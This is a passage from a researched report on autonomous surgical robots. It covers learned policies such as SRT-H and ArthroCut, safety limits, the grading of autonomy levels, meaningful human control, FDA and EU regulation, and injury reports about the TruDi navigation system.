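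The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the policy which of four phases the operation was in: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The policy receives only the last 0.2 seconds of information, too little to show how far the operation has progressed. In the original design, another network, the phase predictor, was supposed to infer the phase from the video.

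The predictor failed when the pictures were unfamiliar. In a test on a dead rabbit, it typically reached the last phase, cutting, within about 10 seconds and could not go back, because the designers allowed it only to move forwards. In the live rabbits, it agreed with the surgeon 24.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among four phases. This illustrates Taylor's warning that learned systems "do not know what they do not know". The predictor had to choose one of the four phases, even when the picture resembled nothing in its training.

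Yee and colleagues also measured what happens when the policy receives the wrong phase. They ran each version 16 times in a simulator. A run succeeded if the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed the jaws on tissue. They recorded a violation if the instrument strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point in the simulated body wall.

| Source of the phase | Success | Violations |
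|---|---|---|
| Correct phase from the simulator | 81% | 19% |
| Predictor trained on simulator pictures | 38% | 25% |
| Predictor trained on video of the demonstrations | 25% | 50% |

This is close to a test of mistaken commands. The policy still received an image of what was happening, but a wrong phase caused errors anyway. A phase number is much simpler than a sentence, and the organs were simulated, so the figures don't apply to SRT-H. But they are a reason not to assume that a learned policy will ignore a wrong instruction because the image contradicts it. A surgeon who pressed the cutting key too early could cause the same kind of error as the predictor did.

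### Choosing a policy by the wrong number

STAR planned its whole line of stitches before it began, so an operator could inspect the plan. A learned policy generates only the next second or two of movement, so the operator has no full plan to inspect. The obvious substitute is to keep some recordings out of the training data and measure how closely the policy's movements match the surgeon's in those recordings.

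Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs and found that this measure can be badly misleading. In one series of tests, they varied how many layers of the picture-processing network could change during training:

| Adjustable layers | Average error against recordings | Violations in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

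The better a design matched the surgeon's recorded movements, the more often it strayed in simulation. This is probably because the recordings contain only situations the surgeon got into, so they can't show what the policy does after its own mistakes. If a manufacturer reported only how well its policy agreed with surgeons, that number could therefore improve as the robot became more dangerous.

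The team instead picked the design that did best in simulated operations, which had a single adjustable layer. This is a better test because the policy has to respond to the consequences of its own movements. But the test's value depends on how realistic the simulator is, and the team used typical values for the softness of the organs instead of measuring the specimen.

### Noticing the unfamiliar

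Taylor said in the interview with Computer Vision News that machine learning methods "need to learn more humility". For a surgical robot, this would mean stopping or asking for help in a situation its training didn't cover.

The rabbit experiment included a simple version, in which the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments with the range seen in the demonstrations before handing over control. All six were in range in one of the three successful operations, but only four were in the other two. Requiring all six to be in range would have prevented those two successes, while a more lenient rule lets the robot start from positions that nobody has demonstrated. The measurements also describe only the instruments, so they would look normal in a rabbit with unusual anatomy.

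A more general approach is to have the policy estimate its own uncertainty. A common method is to train several copies of a network and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning. ZME Science reports that the SRT-H team is exploring uncertainty estimates to flag when the robot may be confused. The review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes systems that shift control between surgeon and robot according to how certain the robot is.

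All of these depend on the robot being uncertain when it is wrong. If every copy of a network was trained on organs with two neatly separated tubes, all the copies may confidently pick the same wrong tube in an organ with three. The red dye test shows that SRT-H can tolerate one unfamiliar appearance, which is useful, but it doesn't show that SRT-H can recognise when it ought to stop.

### Limits outside the policy

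Designers can also put fixed limits around a policy that work even if the policy makes errors. In the rabbit experiments, the robot would stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall. No instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm under the policy's control, and every larger deviation that day occurred while a person was operating the arms.

Electric current flowed only when the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch permitted it. The jaws were closed throughout the 10.8 seconds of cutting.

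None of the automatic conditions depends on which tissue is in the jaws. If the instrument closed on a loop of bowel beside the appendix, the entry-point limit and the first four conditions could all be met, and only the operator could prevent the burn. A virtual boundary around the bowel would help, and engineers can prove that a controller keeps the instrument outside it. But somebody would have to place the boundary on moving tissue and keep it there, which would bring back the registration problem that the learned policy avoided.

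### Three commands for a knee

Another approach is to restrict a policy to commands that a simpler program can check. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for knee replacement. It adapts a general model trained on pictures and text so that it outputs only three commands, for moving, aligning and cutting, with numbers from fixed lists. A filter removes commands that don't make sense, such as a cut before the saw is aligned.

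ArthroCut also has a plan, since its inputs include the surgeon's intended cuts. Because it cuts bone, anyone can compare the finished surface with the planned one, as with ROBODOC. This makes it the easiest to check of the learned systems described here.

ArthroCut learned from 21 knee replacements that surgeons had performed on patients with a commercial robot, but it has made its own cuts only on artificial bone. A knee replacement needs six cuts. In seven test runs, ArthroCut succeeded every time on four of them, but only four times on each of the other two, the cut across the tibia and a bevel at the back of the femur. Lu and colleagues report a success rate of 86%, averaged over the six cuts. All six cuts succeeded in at most four runs, and possibly in only one. When the researchers fitted the implant, a small gap was also visible under the tibial part.

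Their definition of success for a whole run is also fairly lenient. The average deviation from the plan across the six cuts must be no more than 1.5 mm, so a run with five cuts 1 mm off and one 4 mm off would pass.

The rival policies in the same test had the same three commands and, according to the paper's tables, the same restrictions, yet none succeeded more than four times in seven on any cut. Restricting the commands can block some senseless actions, but it doesn't make a policy good at the job. Live information mattered much more. The basic model's average success rate was 12% with only the preoperative scan added, and 68% with the camera, the robot's own state and the tracked positions of the bones added instead.

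That dependence is also a weakness. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that ArthroCut is sensitive to sensor drift and to losing sight of the tracking markers. If a marker slipped, the policy and the filter would both use the same wrong position. A similar common-cause error could defeat ROBODOC's safety volume.

### Camera work before cutting

Some learned systems assist without touching tissue. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes software that controlled the surgeon's view throughout complete kidney removals in live animals, and reports that it provided a better picture than human assistants did. The software learned to recognise the stage of the operation and what the instruments were doing, but it chose how to help by following an explicit map of experts' rules. Camera control is a sensible place to start, because a surgeon notices a badly aimed camera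 at once and it rarely does harm by itself.

Krieger expects automation to reach patients in roughly this order. He told Science Friday in July 2025 that the FDA had recently approved a camera system that follows an operation by itself, and that suction and holding tissue might come in the next few years. Taylor was also less excited about suturing than about some other tasks, and suggested that holding tissue out of the way might be easier.

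Krieger thought procedures such as gallbladder removal would take longer. If SRT-H proved safe and effective in live pigs, a first study in people would follow. Live pigs would add bleeding and breathing to the test. To learn whether "left tube" is a safe instruction, the team would also need to test SRT-H on animals with crossed or branching tubes, which it left out of the recordings.

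## How reviewers and regulators grade the autonomy of cleared robots

SRT-H and ArthroCut are laboratory systems, and the robots that American hospitals can buy are mostly much less autonomous. Audrey Lee and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York counted them in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024). They screened 37,981 FDA records and found 49 surgical robots with clearances from 2015 to 2023. They put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. These are the seven above Level 1:

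| Robot | Level | Automated function | First cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance (keyhole surgery) | 2 | Controls the camera | 2017 |
| CorPath GRX (heart and blood vessels) | 2 | Makes preset movements that help with navigation | 2012 |
| AquaBeam (prostate) | 2 | Cuts along the surgeon's contour | 2017 |
| TMINI (knee) | 2 | Compensates for the surgeon's hand movements | 2023 |
| Mona Lisa (prostate biopsy) | 3 | Proposes targets and positions the needle guide | 2011 |
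| TSolution One (hip and knee) | 3 | Drafts a plan and mills the bone | 2015 |
| ARTAS iX (hair transplants) | 3 | Selects and harvests follicles | 2011 |

Lee and colleagues modified the 2017 scale. Their Level 0 covers only devices with no robotics, which they left out, so every robot they counted is at Level 1 or higher. Teleoperated robots such as the da Vinci are at Level 1 in their count but at Level 0 on the 2017 scale. They also excluded robotic radiotherapy because it needs no incision, so the CyberKnife does not appear.

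Some of the grades are debatable. TMINI is a powered tool that the surgeon holds, and it looks more like Level 1 because it corrects the surgeon's hand without replacing it. A single researcher screened the records, and the review reports no test of whether a second person would have assigned the same levels.

Of the 49 robots, 19 had clinical data in their FDA documents. These included six of the seven robots above Level 1, but only 13 of the 42 at Level 1. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in a hundred, so the more autonomous robots probably had more clinical testing. But "clinical data" can mean a trial without a control group, like the one for TSolution One in knees.

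Nobody seems to have repeated the count since. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still relies on the figure of 49. The count leaves out newer robots such as MIRA, a miniature device for colon surgery that the FDA authorised in February 2024, according to Innolitics' copy of the agency's record, *DEN230025 · Virtual Incision*. MIRA would probably be Level 1, because it is meant to give the surgeon precise control of the instruments.

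HYDROS, the successor to AquaBeam, is harder to grade. AquaBeam is at Level 2 because the surgeon draws the contour, but HYDROS can propose landmarks for the contour. Mona Lisa reached Level 3 by proposing biopsy targets, so HYDROS arguably belongs there too. If so, the FDA cleared HYDROS as substantially equivalent to AquaBeam even though it is one level higher.

### Bone milling at Levels 0, 2, 3 and 4

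Reviewers disagree much more about robots that mill bone, even though these robots have done essentially the same job since 1992.

| Source | Machine | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues | ROBODOC, 1992 | 0 |
| Rivero-Moreno and colleagues | ROBODOC with knee planning, 2000 | 2 |
| Lee and colleagues | TSolution One | 3 |
| *Surgery 4.0* | Active bone-milling robots | 4 |

ROBODOC's Level 0 grade is hard to defend. Rivero-Moreno and colleagues say they follow the 2017 scale, and they describe Level 0 as a surgeon alone controlling the robot's motion, but ROBODOC's surgeon didn't control the motion during milling. Perhaps they reasoned that the robot made no decisions, since a surgeon had chosen the implant and its position. Their table also grades the da Vinci inconsistently, with Level 0 for its approval in 2000, Level 1 for a prostate operation in 2001 and Level 2 for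 tongue surgery in 2005, although the surgeon was moving the instruments throughout.

ROBODOC is Level 2 if the grade depends mainly on who has to supervise the robot. It performs a task that the surgeon has specified, and the surgeon has to supervise it. On the 2017 scale, a Level 3 robot can work without close oversight, and no surgeon would allow that for a robot that mills bone.

Lee and colleagues rate TSolution One at Level 3 because its planning software drafts a plan for each patient. Their definition of Level 3 also requires the robot to monitor the surgical site and update its strategy. TSolution One stops if the bone moves, but stopping doesn't update the plan, so the robot fits the planning part of the definition better than the part about monitoring and updating.

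*Surgery 4.0* grades autonomy by who moves the tool. It puts active bone milling at Level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon, removes the tissue. It says radiosurgery follows the same pattern, and it also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4 because the laser reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. It calls the pacemaker Level 5 "in all but name" because the device senses, decides and acts for years without a doctor's involvement.

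This criterion is simple to apply, but it makes Level 4 much less demanding than in 2017, when Yang and colleagues reserved it for robots that make medical decisions. It would also raise the dental robots that drill by themselves to Level 4, although *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* puts them at Level 2.

None of these criteria is unreasonable. But a hospital comparing two robots labeled "Level 3" and "Level 4" in their brochures can't conclude that the second does more.

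### Four functions instead of one grade

The technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 avoids much of this confusion with its four separate functions. For bone milling, they divide as follows:

| Function | ROBODOC, 1992 | TSolution One |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Surgeon positions the implant | Manufacturer drafts a plan with software |
| Select | Surgeon | Surgeon edits and accepts the plan |
| Execute | Robot | Robot |
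| Monitor | Robot and surgeon | Robot and surgeon |

The two machines differ only in the first row. Lee and colleagues base their Level 3 on that row, and *Surgery 4.0* bases its Level 4 on the third, where nothing has changed since 1992. Readers who see the whole table can disagree about little except the name of the level.

Grading a robot by the four functions still requires judgement. ROBODOC's surgeon chose the implant's position, but the software worked out the cutter's path, so the machine already generated part of the plan in 1992. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* splits selection similarly, letting the robot select small movements within limits approved beforehand. The monitoring row is the least informative because an entry of "robot and surgeon" does not show that both could miss a faulty registration.

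Lee and colleagues criticise the IEC report for concentrating on technical measures and leaving out how surgeons and robots work together. In *The robotic PIANO*, a review of how surgeons control robots, Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026) ask for some of what is missing. They want every gain in a machine's capability to come with a stated operating domain (the conditions in which it may act), a measure of its uncertainty, a supervision plan and a safe way to hand back control. They also warn that a capable function is unsafe if it is unclear who may override it. Much of this would be easy to write down for TSolution One, but harder for a robot that uses machine learning, because its makers may not know the limits of its operating domain.

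Even a more precise description of autonomy wouldn't measure risk, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge depends on the procedure. A surgeon using a Level 1 robot can cut an artery, while ARTAS, at Level 3, does little harm if it chooses a hair follicle badly.

### Meaningful human control

The surgeon still makes the selection with every machine in the table, but could do so by approving whatever appears on the screen. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) argue that approval counts as meaningful control only if the surgeon has enough time and information to make a judgement. They borrow the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 gave the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, without any other information, and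 so has no meaningful control over the weapon despite being involved in every shot.

What this takes depends on the robot:

- With a teleoperated robot, the design already provides it, because the surgeon sees the result of each movement and can correct it.
- With a virtual boundary, the surgeon must be able to override the robot's corrections. If software has learned where to put the boundary, the surgeon has to check it more often.
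- With a robot that carries out a task, the surgeon must watch and be ready to step in.
- With a robot that proposes a strategy, the surgeon must understand the reasons for it and be able to compare it with the alternatives.

Ficuciello and colleagues argue that robots at the same level can need very different amounts of vigilance. They put both ROBODOC and STAR at Level 2, but ROBODOC cuts rigid bone while STAR sutures bowel, which moves unpredictably, so STAR's supervisor has to look more often and judge whether the robot has adapted correctly. They also mention STAR at Level 3 because it generates suturing plans. The comparison is useful, but it understates how hard ROBODOC was to supervise, since the femur could move in its clamp and was surrounded by soft muscle.

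One of their objections is that automation may not help less skilled surgeons. A robot that joined tiny blood vessels by itself could make this surgery available to more patients, because few surgeons can do it by hand. But if only those few can recognise when the robot is going wrong, a less expert surgeon can't meaningfully supervise it. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether training could solve this and leave the question open. It might, since recognising a bad stitch is probably easier than sewing a good one, but somebody would have to test that.

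They also propose an extra level between 3 and 4 for robots that may act without a surgeon's approval in a few emergencies. If an aneurysm bursts, for example, a robot might control the bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan, and waiting could harm the patient. No robot had reached this level when they wrote.

Their standard also affects who is to blame for harm. A surgeon who supervised carelessly might be responsible for harm that proper supervision would have prevented, while one who met the standard could argue that the manufacturer or someone else was responsible. A court applying this standard would need to know how much supervision was enough, but Ficuciello and colleagues give no figure. Measuring how many planted errors supervisors catch could supply one. The physicians who spent 75 seconds on each radiotherapy plan and caught 55% of the flawed ones had some control,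 but a hospital could reasonably decide that this was too little.

A surgeon with enough time and understanding to check a robot's work can still miss an error. ROBODOC's surgeon could have studied the monitor for an hour without noticing that the femur had tilted, because the picture on it used the same faulty registration as the cutter.

### The FDA's three routes to market

The FDA calls machines like the da Vinci "robotically-assisted surgical devices" and avoids the term "surgical robot". The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says such a device is "not actually a robot because it cannot perform surgery without direct human control". A 2015 discussion paper hosted by FDAnews, apparently written by the agency, bases this distinction on a technical definition that requires a robot to have some degree of autonomy. The paper concludes that no robot on the market performs minimally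 invasive surgical tasks autonomously.

This describes the da Vinci accurately, but not every machine the FDA has cleared. According to Innolitics's copy of its database, the agency has a separate product category for orthopaedic systems that plan an operation and carry out surgical movements "under user supervision". That category, which includes robots that mill a thigh bone by themselves, falls under the regulation for stereotaxic instruments, which defines them as rigid frames for positioning probes in the brain or another part of the nervous system.

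A manufacturer can bring a device to the American market in three main ways:

- **510(k) clearance.** The manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. Trials in patients are often unnecessary.
- **De Novo classification.** The device has no predicate, so the FDA classifies it according to its risk. It can then serve as a predicate for later devices.
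- **Premarket approval.** This is the strictest route, for high-risk (Class III) devices, and it usually takes much more time and money.

All 49 robots in the count by Lee and colleagues are Class II, or moderate risk. The FDA set this precedent in 1993 with AESOP, which only held a camera. Forty-four of the 49 used the 510(k) route and five used De Novo. AquaBeam is the only De Novo robot above Level 1. All three Level 3 robots used 510(k), which means they reached the market as equivalents of older devices.

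Each new device needs to resemble only its predicate, so after a series of small changes, the latest device may have little in common with the first. Critics call this predicate creep. Lee and colleagues suggest using levels of autonomy to help decide what counts as equivalent, which could work only if reviewers first agreed on the levels. Lee and colleagues also report speculation that Level 4 and 5 robots would need premarket approval, and a concern that such robots might count as practising medicine, which the FDA generally does not regulate.

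For robots already cleared at Levels 2 and 3, the main protection is that a surgeon reviews the plan and decides what the robot will do. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. Even for current robots, it is adequate only if surgeons catch the errors that matter, and the FDA's summaries for HYDROS don't report whether they do. The agency expects manufacturers to provide training programmes but does not supervise or accredit surgeons' training, so it doesn't control the quality of the review it relies on.

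The rules may change. The FDA issued draft guidance for surgical robots in September 2026 (Kelly, 2026). It also plans a two-day public workshop on how to evaluate systems with autonomous or remote capabilities.

### European law on devices and AI

In the European Union, a surgical robot needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The regulation generally requires more clinical evidence than the rules it replaced, under which ROBODOC was sold without prior clinical trials.

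*Surgery 4.0* objects that the regulation assumes a device stays the same after certification, but a learning system may retrain itself or slowly get worse. This is a good objection to software that keeps learning in use, but a weaker one to a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes, because that network is as fixed as ROBODOC's program. A frozen network's performance can still decline if patients or cameras change, which is a reason to keep monitoring it. The article proposes thresholds for automatically suspending a system.

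Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires the maker of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Ficuciello and colleagues ask for something similar. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body has to certify the device. But the Act probably doesn't cover a robot that only follows rules written by programmers, so the makers of two robots that cut the same bone could have different legal duties.

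These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date should apply to surgical robots, because it is meant for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It is unclear how surgeons will put the duty into practice. *Surgery 4.0* describes an ongoing survey of surgeons, hospitals and manufacturers on whether surgical technology needs its own guidelines under the Act, with results planned for December 2026.

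### Injuries reported after AI was added

Once a device is on sale, the FDA collects reports of malfunctions and injuries. In February 2026 a news investigation used these reports to examine TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The surgeon holds the instruments and a screen shows where they are inside the patient's head, so TruDi is not a robot. Its maker added machine learning in 2021 to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon picks.

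In the three years or so that TruDi was on the market before the change, the FDA received eight reports about it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in cases where the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

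That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year, but it does not show a ninefold rise in danger. The number of reports is

R = n · p · s

where n is the number of operations, p is the chance that something goes wrong in one of them, and s is the average number of reports filed per problem. If surgeons used TruDi three times as often and each problem led to three times as many reports, R would rise ninefold with no change in p. The FDA's reports don't supply n or s. Manufacturers and hospitals may both report the same event, and many other events probably go unreported.

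The reports also can't establish cause. The FDA warns that they may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified, and that a report doesn't necessarily mean the device was faulty. For example, Medtronic reviewed at least 16 reports that the AI in its heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, and concluded that the device had missed only one. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it from the reports alone.

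The most common complaint about TruDi is also ambiguous, because a navigation system can show an instrument in the wrong place after a bad registration or a slipped tracker, with or without AI. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that the company accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and the companies involved deny them. Both suits also concern operations by the same surgeon, so they are not independent evidence about the device.

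These reports are still useful as a warning, because a cluster of similar complaints gives investigators a reason to examine a device, even if they can't predict what they will find. Mariah Taylor (2026) reports in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that the patient-safety organisation ECRI opened its own reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. More reports should make patterns easier to spot, but they still won't show how many operations were performed.

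Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, because a manufacturer or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Researchers linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Reuters describes this as about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters the agency was struggling to keep up with new AI devices. One of its specialist AI teams lost about 15 of its 40 scientists in 2025. A spokesperson for the health department said the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product.

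To compare rates, researchers need to follow every patient, including those with no complications. The FDA encourages research institutions, professional societies, device experts and manufacturers to set up patient registries. The agency cleared da Vinci-type devices for operations common in cancer patients on the basis of 30 days of follow-up, and registries could reveal longer-term results. According to a record copied by Innolitics, the da Vinci's manufacturer later used a retrospective cohort study of survival after prostate removal to support dropping a warning about cancer outcomes. A cohort has a known number of operations and a comparison group, although surgeons may have chosen different patients for each method.

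Even a good registry might show only that patients did worse with a device, not why. To tell a registration error from a bad path proposed by the AI, an investigator would need the registration data, the tracked positions of the instruments and the path on the screen at the time. Reports to the FDA often lack these details.
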